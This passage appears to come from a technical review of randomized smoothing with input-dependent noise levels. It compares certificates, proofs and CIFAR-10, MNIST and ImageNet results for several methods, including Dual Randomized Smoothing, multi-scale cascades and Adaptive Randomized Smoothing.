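Here σ_b is the base noise level, D_k(x) is the average distance from x to its k nearest training images, and m is a constant that shifts the overall noise level. The experiments use k = 20, with m = 5 for CIFAR-10 and m = 1.5 for MNIST, so that the images with the closest neighbours get a noise level of roughly σ_b and the others get more.

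They reason that an isolated input is probably far from the boundary, whereas the network has to fit its boundary closely around a dense cluster of training images. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a cluster of nearly identical images from one class may also be far from any boundary.

Moving x by one unit changes its distance to any fixed training image by at most one unit, so its average distance to any fixed set of k training images also changes by at most one unit. D_k(x) is the smallest of these averages, and the minimum of several functions cannot change faster than the fastest of them. D_k(x) therefore changes by at most one unit, and log σ(x) by at most r. An approximate nearest-neighbour search could break this bound, because missing a neighbour can make the noise level jump.

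The classifier must store its training images, which take up about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10. This store never changes, unlike a memory of earlier queries, so every device with the same copy computes the same σ(x).

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The main experiments compare constant noise of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50 with varying noise at the same base levels. Súkeník and colleagues report that varying noise gives higher certified accuracy at 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower certified accuracy at 0.50. The clearest improvement is that certified accuracy drops less abruptly as the radius grows (a gentler "waterfall"), because images with different noise levels have different maximum radii.

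The formula for the reduction in radius explains this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the noise function raises the noise by about 5% on average. If p_A stayed the same, the constant-noise radius would also rise by 5%, but the correction for varying noise offsets part of that gain. The net gain is between 4% and 5% at a base level of 0.12 and about 3% at 0.25. At 0.50 the correction is larger than the gain, and the net loss is about 3%.

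Varying the noise hardly changed standard accuracy. Averaged over eight training runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.1% with constant noise and 85.2% with varying noise at a base level of 0.12, 79.2% and 78.0% at 0.25, and 67.4% and 67.3% at 0.50. On MNIST, the two differed by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Súkeník and colleagues call all of these differences statistically insignificant, but the drop of 1.2 points at 0.25 may be significant. The standard deviations between runs were 1.3 and 0.4 points, so with eight runs each, the drop is about two and a half times its standard error. It is probably due to the higher average noise, which lowers accuracy whether or not the noise varies.

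Varying the noise did not even out accuracy across classes either. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies stayed near 8, 10 and 12 points at the three base noise levels.

They also tried the varying noise on the base classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained. This removes the differences between training runs, but these classifiers were trained for the lower, constant noise. A rate of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 82.8%, from 76.6% to 76.2% and from 65.8% to 64.9%, and made accuracy slightly less even across classes.

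### The same average noise, held constant

These comparisons don't show whether the gains come from varying the noise or simply from using more of it. To separate the two, Súkeník and colleagues ran an ablation, reported in the appendix, in which they raised the constant noise to the average of the varying noise (0.126, 0.263 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10). They trained the base classifiers at the same levels.

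The varying noise no longer gave an advantage in certified accuracy at any of the three levels on either dataset. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also the same to within a tenth of a point.

| Noise when certifying | Base 0.12 | Base 0.25 | Base 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the base level | 85.1% | 79.2% | 67.4% |
| Varying, r = 0.01 | 85.2% | 78.0% | 67.3% |
| Constant, at the average level | 85.3% | 78.0% | 67.3% |

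Each certified accuracy curve in this ablation comes from a single training run, and accuracy can differ between runs by a point or two, so the ablation could have missed a small benefit. But it is the fairest comparison in the paper, and it suggests that the gains in the main experiments came from the extra noise. A constant σ about 5% higher could give the same gains with a simpler certificate.

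One reason is that the noise barely varied. At r = 0.01, an image whose neighbours are 15 units away gets only 10.5% more noise than an image whose neighbours are 5 units away. Sun and colleagues found that the best noise level varies substantially between CIFAR-10 images, so adjustments of a few per cent can provide little of the possible benefit. Raising r to 0.05 would increase the difference to 65%, but at σ₀ = 0.5 it would cut the radius by more than half.

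Varying the noise during training did not change this conclusion. With r = 0.01 at certification and a rate of 0.04 in training, certified accuracy improved at large radii and accuracy became more even across classes, but standard accuracy fell somewhat. Súkeník and colleagues also compared a training rate of 0.01 with constant training noise of the same average. On CIFAR-10, the constant noise did clearly better at 0.12 and about equally well at 0.25. The varying noise did better at 0.50, which they attribute to chance differences between training runs. They conclude that this noise function may not be worth using until someone has evaluated it more precisely.

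### Synthetic data on which varying noise wins

The method does better on the synthetic data in which one class fills a narrow cone. Súkeník and colleagues tested it in 6, 18 and 60 dimensions as well as in 2, 180 and 400. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.3% in 6 dimensions, from 86.0% to 88.6% in 18 and from 83.0% to 85.0% in 60, and the certified radii also grew. In these three cases they set the base noise level a fifth below the constant level and let the noise function raise it where the data are sparse.

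The noise varied much more here than on images, with a cap at five times the base level. In 60 dimensions, with a base level of 0.8 and r = 0.03, the certified radius of a point at the cap is only about 61% of what constant noise at that level would give. But the constant-noise radius is proportional to σ₀, so the point's radius is still about three times what it would be at the base level, provided p_A does not fall.

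The data also suit the noise function, because points are densest at the tip of the cone, where the region is narrow and strong noise would erase it. For photographs, Súkeník and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference in content, and that the noise function therefore gives extra noise to the wrong images. They suggest using a distance measure that better reflects image content. This could improve the choice of images, but the certificate would still limit how much σ changes per unit of Euclidean distance, because it measures the size of the attack in Euclidean distance.

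### Learning the noise function with a network

The nearest-neighbour rule has a fixed form and needs the training data at deployment. Bergstrom and colleagues replace it with a neural network that computes σ(x) from the image. Their certificate needs only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, Lip(σ), and a minimum noise level, σ_min. Both are easy to enforce. The sizes of the weight matrices limit the Lipschitz constant, and the last layer adds σ_min to a non-negative number.

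Averaging the base classifier's scores over the noisy copies, instead of counting votes, gives a smoothed score p(x) for each class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, states the standard certificate in terms of Φ⁻¹(p(x)). When the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, this quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The gap between its values for the top two classes therefore closes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap at x by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

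The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters because p(x) cannot exceed 1. With constant Gaussian noise, the smoothed score changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, so a certificate based directly on scores cannot give a radius above 1.25σ. Bergstrom and colleagues say that earlier Lipschitz-type certificates for varying noise had this weakness. One of these is from *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2022), which shifts the noise in a direction learned from the training data. Its radii have a closed form and need no sampling.

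For a learned noise network, Bergstrom and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has the Lipschitz constant

L = (1/σ_min) × (1 + 2·Lip(σ)·C), with C = q·h(q)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min)).

Here φ is the standard normal density, h is the density of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and q is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability p_min. The smoothed scores must all lie between p_min and 1 − p_min. The certified radius is (1/(2L))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are now the smoothed scores of the top two classes. If the noise level is constant, Lip(σ) is zero and the formula gives the standard radius.

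The proof differentiates p(x). Moving x has two effects on the noisy copies.

1. It moves their centre. This changes p(x) by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ(x) per unit, and the worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary.
2. It changes their spread. This changes p(x) by at most 2·Lip(σ)·q·h(q)/σ(x) per unit, with q taken at p instead of p_min. The worst case is a base classifier that responds to the length of the noise vector.

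Adding the two limits and dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) converts the result to the Φ⁻¹ scale. Replacing σ(x) with σ_min and p with p_min then gives L.

One step of the printed proof covers only directions in which the noise increases. Where the noise decreases, the same calculation gives C at 1 − p instead of p. Because the final bound uses the largest value in the permitted range, it covers both cases, provided C falls as p rises. Bergstrom and colleagues prove this condition only for p near one half. For d = 784, the dimension of MNIST, they checked it graphically down to p = 10⁻¹⁰.

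### The dimension reappears in the bound

For p_min near one half, C is approximately √(d/2). The chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom is close to a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so its density in the middle is about 1/√(4πd). Multiplying by q ≈ d and dividing by φ(0) = 1/√(2π) gives √(d/2). That is 19.8 for MNIST, 39 for CIFAR-10 and 314 for ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. A smaller p_min raises C slightly, to 21.6 for MNIST at p_min = 10⁻⁷. So

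L ≈ (1 + √(2d)·Lip(σ))/σ_min.

To keep half of the constant-noise radius at σ_min, Lip(σ) can be at most 1/√(2d). This limit is 0.025 for MNIST, 0.013 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0016 for ImageNet.

This is nearly the same restriction as in the semi-elastic certificate. Near x, a noise function with slope Lip(σ) has a rate of about Lip(σ)/σ₀, so the square root in that certificate's formula becomes √(1 + 2d·Lip(σ)²). Bergstrom and colleagues add the two effects, whereas the pairwise test takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding gives a total at most √2 times as large, which reduces the radius by at most about 30%, but their formula uses only the ordinary chi-squared distribution and avoids the numerical trouble.

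A more serious loss comes from σ_min, which the radius formula uses for every input, even one whose own noise level is much higher. More noise at x can therefore enlarge the radius only by making the smoothed score more confident, and it usually makes the score less confident. In most cases, constant noise at σ_min would give a larger certified radius than noise chosen by the learned network.

A small change to the theorem would fix this. Within a ball of radius R around x₀, the noise level is at least σ₀ − Lip(σ)·R, and this value can take the place of σ_min. If m is half the gap between the top two classes on the Φ⁻¹ scale, solving for R gives

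R = σ₀m/(1 + 2·Lip(σ)·C + Lip(σ)·m).

For an input with σ₀ = 1.3, σ_min = 0.65 and a small Lip(σ), this would roughly double the certified radius.

### The published settings do not give the published radii

Bergstrom and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with a two-layer base classifier that reached 98% accuracy on clean images. They state that σ_min = 0.65, p_min = 10⁻⁷ and Lip(σ) = 0.5. With d = 784, the formula gives

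L = (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 21.6)/0.65 ≈ 35.

The theorem allows a gap of at most 2 × 5.20 between two classes, since Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻⁷) is 5.20. Dividing this gap by 2L gives a maximum radius of 0.15. The rescaling applied to the scores lowers the highest possible score slightly further, to 1 − 9 × 10⁻⁷, which reduces the maximum radius to 0.14.

Their plot of certified accuracy extends to a radius of 3. They write that the learned noise matches the accuracy of constant noise at levels 0.25 and 0.5 when the radius is small, and the robustness of constant noise at level 1.0 when the radius is large. But with the stated settings, the certified accuracy of the learned noise should be zero at every radius above 0.15.

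For MNIST at p_A = 1 − 10⁻⁷, the exact pairwise test fails once the noise at the second input is 13% higher than at the first. Starting from σ₀ = 0.65, a noise function with a slope of 0.5 can rise that much within a distance of 0.17. So no proof that uses only the smoothed scores and these limits on the noise could certify a radius larger than 0.17 for such an input, and the looseness of the bound does not explain the discrepancy.

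The trained network might be much flatter than its limit of 0.5, since training penalised large weights as well as enforcing the limit. The theorem holds for any valid Lipschitz constant, including one below 0.5. The table shows how flat the network would have to be for an input with the highest possible score, and how much the noise could then differ between two MNIST images 10 units apart, a typical distance.

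| Certified radius | Largest Lip(σ) | Largest difference in σ between two images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A network flat enough for a radius of 3 would use almost the same noise for every image. The paper enforces the limit with spectral normalisation, which also makes this explanation less likely. The usual form of spectral normalisation rescales every weight matrix to a fixed size at each step, so the penalty on large weights would have no effect. The actual slope could still be lower, since multiplying the sizes of the matrices often overestimates it. But the paper doesn't report a measured constant for the trained network or link to any code, and its appendix contains only proofs.

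Sampling error is a separate problem. The experiments used 1,000 noisy copies per image, and the paper describes no confidence bound on the smoothed scores. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 samples, no lower confidence bound that is valid for every base classifier can exceed 0.9931, even if every copy gets the highest score. This limits the certified radius to 2.46 for constant noise at σ = 1 and to 0.07 for the learned noise, with L near 35. If the curves use plain averages, the baselines are not certificates with a stated failure probability either.

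The theorem appears sound, given the graphical check of C. The reported running time of about 9 milliseconds per image is plausible for such small networks. The plotted radii above 0.15 are unproved. Either the trained network had a Lipschitz constant far below 0.5, or the radii came from a different calculation. The training objective, as printed, has the wrong sign and would minimize the average radius, but this is probably a misprint.

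Bergstrom and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their radius is the first without a memory to outperform standard smoothing. Their comparison omits the most informative baseline, constant noise at 0.65. This level lies between 0.5 and 1.0, so on a dataset as easy as MNIST it might by itself combine high accuracy at small radii with good robustness at larger ones. Súkeník and colleagues' apparent gains disappeared in a comparison of this kind.

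## Repair by certifying that the noise is constant nearby

A noise function that changes slowly everywhere can change only a little in total. Noise levels can differ much more between images if the function jumps, provided that no jump lies inside a certified ball. Wang and colleagues kept jumps out of certified balls by storing regions as queries arrived, which made their answers depend on the order of the queries. Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, stores no regions. It treats the choice of noise level as a separate classification problem and certifies that choice with ordinary randomized smoothing.

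### Two smoothed classifiers in sequence

The first smoothed classifier is the estimator. Its classes are noise levels from a short list, which in the main CIFAR-10 experiments contains 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator adds noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of the input, and a network picks a level from the list for each copy. The level with the most votes becomes σ(x). If q is its share of the votes, the standard theorem guarantees that the same level wins everywhere within

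R_σ = σ_e Φ⁻¹(q).

The second smoothed classifier labels the input in the usual way with noise level σ(x), and its certified radius is R_c = σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A). The certified radius of the whole system is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

An attacked image passes through both stages, so the estimator uses the attacked pixels and doesn't need the clean original. The noise level σ(x) is also a proper function of the input, unlike in the gradient searches, because it is the outcome of the exact vote, which sampling only estimates.

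Both stages use denoised smoothing. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, removes the noise from each copy in a single step. An ordinary pretrained classifier then classifies the cleaned copy, so the same classifier can work at several noise levels.

The estimator uses the same noise level σ_e for every input. With 10,000 copies, sampling error caps R_σ at about 3.2σ_e, so σ_e should be at least as large as the largest level on the list. Sun and colleagues set it to 1.0. The estimator therefore receives every image with heavy noise, even those the classifier will label at σ = 0.25. The method still relies on a single noise level, now in the estimator rather than the classifier. But choosing among three levels is easier than recognising an object, and a wrong choice often loses only part of the radius.

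### Why the smaller radius is sound

Let δ be any perturbation shorter than both R_σ and R_c. Then

g(x + δ; σ(x + δ)) = g(x + δ; σ(x)) = g(x; σ(x)).

The first equality holds because the estimator returns the same noise level everywhere within R_σ. The second follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem at the fixed level σ(x). Together they prove the deployed classifier's guarantee, which the early papers on per-input methods reported without proof.

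Each equality can fail if an unlucky sample produces too large a radius. If this happens with probability at most β for the estimator and α for the classifier, the certificate is wrong with probability at most α + β. The two stages may share noise samples, because the second certificate matters only when the estimator returns the true σ(x), which does not depend on the samples.

Sun and colleagues allow each stage a failure probability of 0.0005, so the total is the usual 0.001. The stricter bound reduces the classifier's radius only slightly, from 0.8277 to 0.8267 with σ = 1, 100,000 copies and 80% agreement.

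The dimension limit does not apply to this certificate, because the noise level is the same throughout the certified ball.

### An image far from a switch, and one close to it

The example image from earlier has radii of 0.58 at σ = 0.25, 0.64 at σ = 0.5 and 0.13 at σ = 1.0. The table shows what the dual method certifies for it under three possible outcomes of the estimator's vote, with σ_e = 1.0 and no sampling error.

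| Votes for 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | R_σ | R_c | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 85%, 5% | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 38%, 60%, 2% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 48%, 47%, 5% | none | none | none |

In the first case, the estimator selects a level with high confidence, and the image keeps the full radius of its best level. In the second, the image lies close to a switch between levels, and the radius drops to 0.25, although constant noise at level 0.25 or 0.5 would certify a radius of about 0.6. In the third, no level has a majority, so Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies none and the system abstains.

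The loss in the second case is avoidable, because the classifier returns the same label at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The certificate only has to exclude σ = 1.0, which cannot win a three-way vote with less than a third of the copies. Its share is 2% at this image and cannot reach a third within a distance of Φ⁻¹(1/3) − Φ⁻¹(0.02), or 1.62. Within 0.58, the deployed classifier therefore uses σ = 0.25 or σ = 0.5 and gives the same answer with either. Sun and colleagues do not use this refinement, which would need a second classification certificate for images near a switch, and α would have to cover that certificate too.

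### Training the estimator and paying for it

To create training data for the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every level on the list, using only 100 noisy copies per level. A wrong choice of level reduces the radius more for some images than for others, so they give each level a target weight proportional to the exponential of its radius, rather than labelling the image only with the best level. In their example, an image with radii 0, 1.6 and 0 gets weights of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while one with radii 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. Training then penalises a mistake on the first image much more heavily.

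A second term in the training objective, the consistency term, penalises the estimator when its choice varies between noisy copies of the same image. This makes R_σ larger, so fewer images have R_σ smaller than R_c. The soft weights make very poor choices rarer, but both refinements also make the estimator pick the exact best noise level less often. The consistency term improves certified accuracy at large radii and slightly lowers it at small ones.

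Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on images with noise at the level the estimator assigned to each. On CIFAR-10, they then retrain the estimator to match the fine-tuned classifier. The whole process took 19.5 hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about 5,900 card-hours for ImageNet, including 5,400 to certify the training images at each noise level. Much of this computation may be unnecessary, because in tests on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images gave nearly the same results, as did an estimator with 20 layers instead of 110.

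Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies takes 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 seconds for constant noise. The 60% increase comes from the estimator's vote, which adds time for every image.

### Different models for different noise levels

The proof allows a different base classifier at each noise level, because the system uses only one level, and therefore one model, throughout the certified ball. Sun and colleagues use this to turn the estimator into a router that sends each image to an expert. They paired one expert for σ = 0.25 with another for σ = 1.0, and replacing two weak experts with stronger ones improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Routing doesn't improve an expert's predictions on the images sent to it, so a weak expert limits the whole system.

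Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) had already smoothed the router in *Robust and Accurate* before Sun and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues present their smoothed router as an advance over a 2021 design that certifies its router with deterministic methods, which scale poorly to large networks. The 2022 system, ACES, chooses between a smoothed classifier and an undefended but more accurate network. When the router certifiably selects the smoothed classifier, the certified radius is the smaller of the router's radius and the classifier's, and each test uses half of α. When the router selects the undefended network, the answer has no certificate.

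Used alone on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier in ACES had 57.2% standard accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Horváth and colleagues sent only 45% of the images to it and the rest to the undefended network, which raised standard accuracy to 80.0% but lowered certified accuracy to 28.2%. Dual Randomized Smoothing applies the same argument to a choice among several noise levels, each of which leads to a certified classifier.

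### Trying the heaviest noise first

A system can also adapt the noise without an estimator. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) run a cascade of smoothed classifiers that starts with the heaviest noise. If more than half of the noisy copies of the input at σ = 1.0 get the same label, the cascade returns that label. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then σ = 0.25, and abstains if no level produces a majority.

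The radius of the level that answered is not a valid certificate for the whole procedure. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* for cascades that return the answer of the first member able to certify the input. Suppose the first member cannot certify x, and the second certifies the label "dog". At a nearby input x′, the first member may certify "cat", and the cascade then answers "cat". Both members' certificates are true, but the attacker has changed which member answers. The early per-input searches made the same kind of error, since the attacker could change the noise level.

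The error has large effects in practice. Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades of networks with deterministic certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One cascade with a supposed certified accuracy of 97% had an accuracy of 11% under attack. The attacked cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member.

Jeong and Shin avoid the error by including the earlier levels in the certificate. Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k with label A. Its certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

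- σ_k Φ⁻¹(p_A), the ordinary radius at the level that answered.
- σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,B}) for every heavier level σ_j and every class B other than A, where p_{j,B} is the share of copies at level σ_j that f labels B. Within this distance, B cannot win a majority at σ_j.

If A gains a majority at a heavier noise level, the cascade stops earlier but gives the same answer. The noise level may therefore change inside the certified ball as long as the label stays the same. This condition is weaker than the one in Dual Randomized Smoothing.

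For example, suppose f returns "dog" on 45% of the copies at σ = 1.0, "cat" on 30% and other classes on the rest. There is no majority, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where f returns "dog" on 90% of the copies. The ordinary radius is 0.64. At σ = 1.0, "cat" cannot reach a majority within a distance of Φ⁻¹(0.7), or 0.52, so the certified radius is 0.52. If f returned "cat" on 48% of the copies at σ = 1.0, the certified radius would be only 0.05.

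Two details could cause errors in an implementation. The restated theorem in the appendix takes the minimum of zero and the distance for each rival class instead of the maximum. As printed, it would give a radius of zero whenever the cascade passes the first level. The procedure also divides α by the number of levels the cascade has tried. That number depends on the samples, so the total failure probability could exceed α for borderline images. Fixing the split in advance, to cover every bound that any level might need, would remove this doubt.

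### Where the cascade loses radius

The cascade stops at the highest noise level that produces a majority, even if a lower level would give a larger radius. The example image has 55% agreement at σ = 1.0, so it gets a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.5 would give 0.64. Sun and colleagues criticise the cascade for this bias towards high noise.

Requiring more than a simple majority does not solve the problem. With a threshold of p₀, the certificate must keep the vote above p₀ instead of one half, which reduces the ordinary radius to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)). When Jeong and Shin raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.9%, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 21.7% to 16.9%.

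The cascade also cannot correct a wrong label that wins a majority at σ = 1.0. In Jeong and Shin's breakdown for CIFAR-10, constant noise at σ = 1.0 produced no majority on 43.8% of the images and a wrong majority on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share with no majority to 5.0% but raised the share with a wrong majority to 14.5%, since each further level is another chance to settle on a wrong label.

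They therefore fine-tune the diffusion model with two additional losses. One strengthens the correct class when the classifier is right or unsure. The other pushes apart the predictions for two noisy copies of an image when both get the same wrong label. This splits the vote on images that the model would otherwise mislabel, so that their label can be decided at a lower noise level.

The predictions at different noise levels also need to agree. When Jeong and Shin built the cascade from classifiers trained separately for each noise level, its standard accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 80.5% for a single classifier behind a shared diffusion model without fine-tuning.

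An appendix to their paper describes another rule, which repairs the early searches more directly. It certifies the image at every level on the list and uses the level with the largest radius. The sound radius is then half the difference between σΦ⁻¹(p_A) at the chosen level and the largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p_B) for any other class B at any level. If all the wrong votes for the example image go to one class, these values are 0.64 and −0.13, so the certified radius is 0.38, whereas the early methods would have reported 0.64.

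This rule needs neither a memory nor an estimator, and the dimension limit does not apply because the certificate uses the votes at every level. However, every query requires a vote at all three levels. Jeong and Shin prefer the cascade for this reason, and because comparing several close votes takes too many noisy copies for a fast prediction.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent from Sun and colleagues' experiments, with 10,000 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 0.001. Both adaptive methods choose among noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The first row gives the highest accuracy at each radius that any of these levels achieves when held constant.

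| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant σ, not fine-tuned | 86.6 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Constant σ = 0.5, not fine-tuned | 73.5 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dual, not fine-tuned | 68.3 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
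| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

The fine-tuned dual method beats the cascade at every radius except 0, where it is six points behind. Its relative gains at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%, as given in the conference abstract by Sun and colleagues. The preprint's abstract still lists 19.2%, 24.2% and 20.6%, which do not match the preprint's own table.

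Constant noise is a much stronger baseline. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned dual method certifies 45.27% of the images, while a constant σ = 0.25 certifies 57.02% and a constant σ = 0.5 certifies 49.46%, both without fine-tuning. The dual method certifies more images than the best constant level only at radii of 1.5 and above.

Jeong and Shin object to comparisons with the best constant noise level at each radius, because no single classifier achieves all of those results. The objection is reasonable when one system has to serve many radii. It does not apply to the single classifier with constant σ = 0.5, which beats the dual method without fine-tuning at every radius in the table up to 1.5.

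Without fine-tuning, the dual method has 68.3% standard accuracy and 3.5% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. No single constant noise level on the list has both high standard accuracy and nonzero certified accuracy at that radius.

The comparison is uneven because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for the dual method and used Jeong and Shin's fine-tuned diffusion model for the cascade, but did not fine-tune the constant-noise baselines. In Jeong and Shin's experiments with another classifier, fine-tuning the classifier at σ = 0.5 raised constant-noise certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.6% to 52.7%. Fine-tuning the baselines would therefore probably widen the dual method's deficit at small radii and reduce its lead at large ones.

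The dual method's lead over the cascade may also depend on the classifier. Jeong and Shin report 79.6% standard accuracy for their fine-tuned cascade, and certified accuracies of 40.5% at radius 0.5, 25.0% at 1.0, 16.2% at 1.5 and 8.8% at 2.0. All five figures are higher than in Sun and colleagues' rerun, and the fine-tuned dual method beats only the one at radius 0.5. Both methods would have to be run with the better classifier to settle which is stronger.

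### How much the estimator loses

For each image, the best level on the list gives at least as large a radius as any constant level. A perfect estimator with an unlimited R_σ would therefore match or beat the first row of the table at every radius. The dual method without fine-tuning falls below that row by 16 points at radius 0.5 and by 18 points at radius 0. Almost all of this gap arises because the estimator picks a poor level or its R_σ is too small.

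Sun and colleagues' experiments with other lists of noise levels support the same conclusion. Adding 0.75 to the list gave the estimator more choice but lowered certified accuracy at every radius, for example from 41.3% to 35.0% at radius 0.5. They suggest that the best level becomes harder to predict and certify. A longer list also creates more switches and splits votes between neighbouring levels.

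A shorter list of noise levels did better at small radii. With only σ = 0.25 and 0.5, and no fine-tuning, standard accuracy was 78.4%, about five points higher than with a constant σ = 0.5. At radii between 0.5 and 1.25, certified accuracy was one to three points lower than with the constant level, and at 1.5 it was slightly higher. This is the closest the dual method comes to a clear gain over the constant level on equal terms, but the two-level version certifies nothing at radius 1.75 or above.

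Unlike the dual method, the cascade gives an image the same radius as constant noise at the heaviest level if it stops at that level, because the certificate then has no earlier levels to cover. Apart from sampling variation, the cascade therefore never does worse at any radius than its heaviest level alone. Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results confirm this. With the same fine-tuned diffusion model, replacing constant σ = 0.5 with a cascade of 0.5 and 0.25 raised standard accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1%, while certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 changed by at most 0.4 points.

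The cascade is also faster on average, taking 20.21 seconds per image in Sun and colleagues' measurements, because many images stop at the first level. An image that needs all three levels takes 42.21 seconds, almost twice as long as with the dual method.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, both adaptive methods choose between 0.5 and 1.0. Sun and colleagues report the following certified accuracies in per cent.

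| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.5, not fine-tuned | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Constant σ = 1.0, not fine-tuned | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, not fine-tuned | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The fine-tuned dual method again beats the cascade at middle radii, by 4.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.0 at 1.0 and 2.8 at 1.5. But constant σ = 0.5, without any fine-tuning, matches or beats the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. The dual method improves on that baseline only at radius 2.0, where it certifies 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade and 24.0% for constant σ = 1.0.

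The estimator is probably again the reason for the weak result at radius 2.0. An image can be certified at that radius only if the classifier smooths it with σ = 1.0 and the estimator's own radius is also at least 2.0, which requires nearly 98% of the estimator's votes to agree. The cascade doesn't depend on such agreement because it tests every image with σ = 1.0.

All the percentages in this table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. If so, the standard error of an entry near 50% is about two percentage points, and the small differences between rows could be sampling error. The eight-point gap between the cascade and the dual method at radius 2.0 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

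## Repair by adapting only to a noisy view of the input

Dual Randomized Smoothing takes a vote to choose one noise level for each image. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS) also adapts to the image, but it does so anew for every vote, using only a noisy copy of the image. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate stays sound with such choices if the noise across all steps meets a total fixed in advance.

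### Two noisy copies for every vote

Each vote takes two steps.

1. The system adds noise at level σ₁ to the input x, which gives a first noisy copy, m₁. A network turns m₁ into a mask w(m₁), a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. The system multiplies x by the mask and adds fresh noise, which gives a second noisy copy, m₂.

The base classifier labels a weighted average of m₁ and m₂. The system repeats this with new noise for every vote, so each vote has its own mask, and returns the most frequent label.

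An attacked image goes through the same steps, so the deployed classifier needs neither a memory nor the clean original. In the early per-input methods, the noise level was a function of x, so the attacker could change it directly. Here the mask is a function of m₁, so the attacker can only change the distribution of m₁, and the noise in the first step limits how much.

### Measuring how well noise hides a perturbation

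The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of publishing statistics about a dataset without revealing whether a particular person is in it. Noise added to the statistics protects that person if the published result is nearly as likely with their record as without it. Similarly, noise added to an image can hide whether someone has perturbed it. Lécuyer and colleagues derived smoothing certificates from differential privacy in 2019, but Cohen and colleagues soon replaced them with a tighter radius.

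A newer definition, f-differential privacy, recovers the tight radius. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines it using a tester who sees one output and has to decide which of two inputs produced it. For every rate of false alarms, the function f gives a lower limit on the rate of missed detections. In the Gaussian version, a single number μ determines f, and the two inputs are at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. At μ = 3, the tester can at best get both error rates down to 7%. For a perturbation of length a and noise level σ, μ is a/σ.

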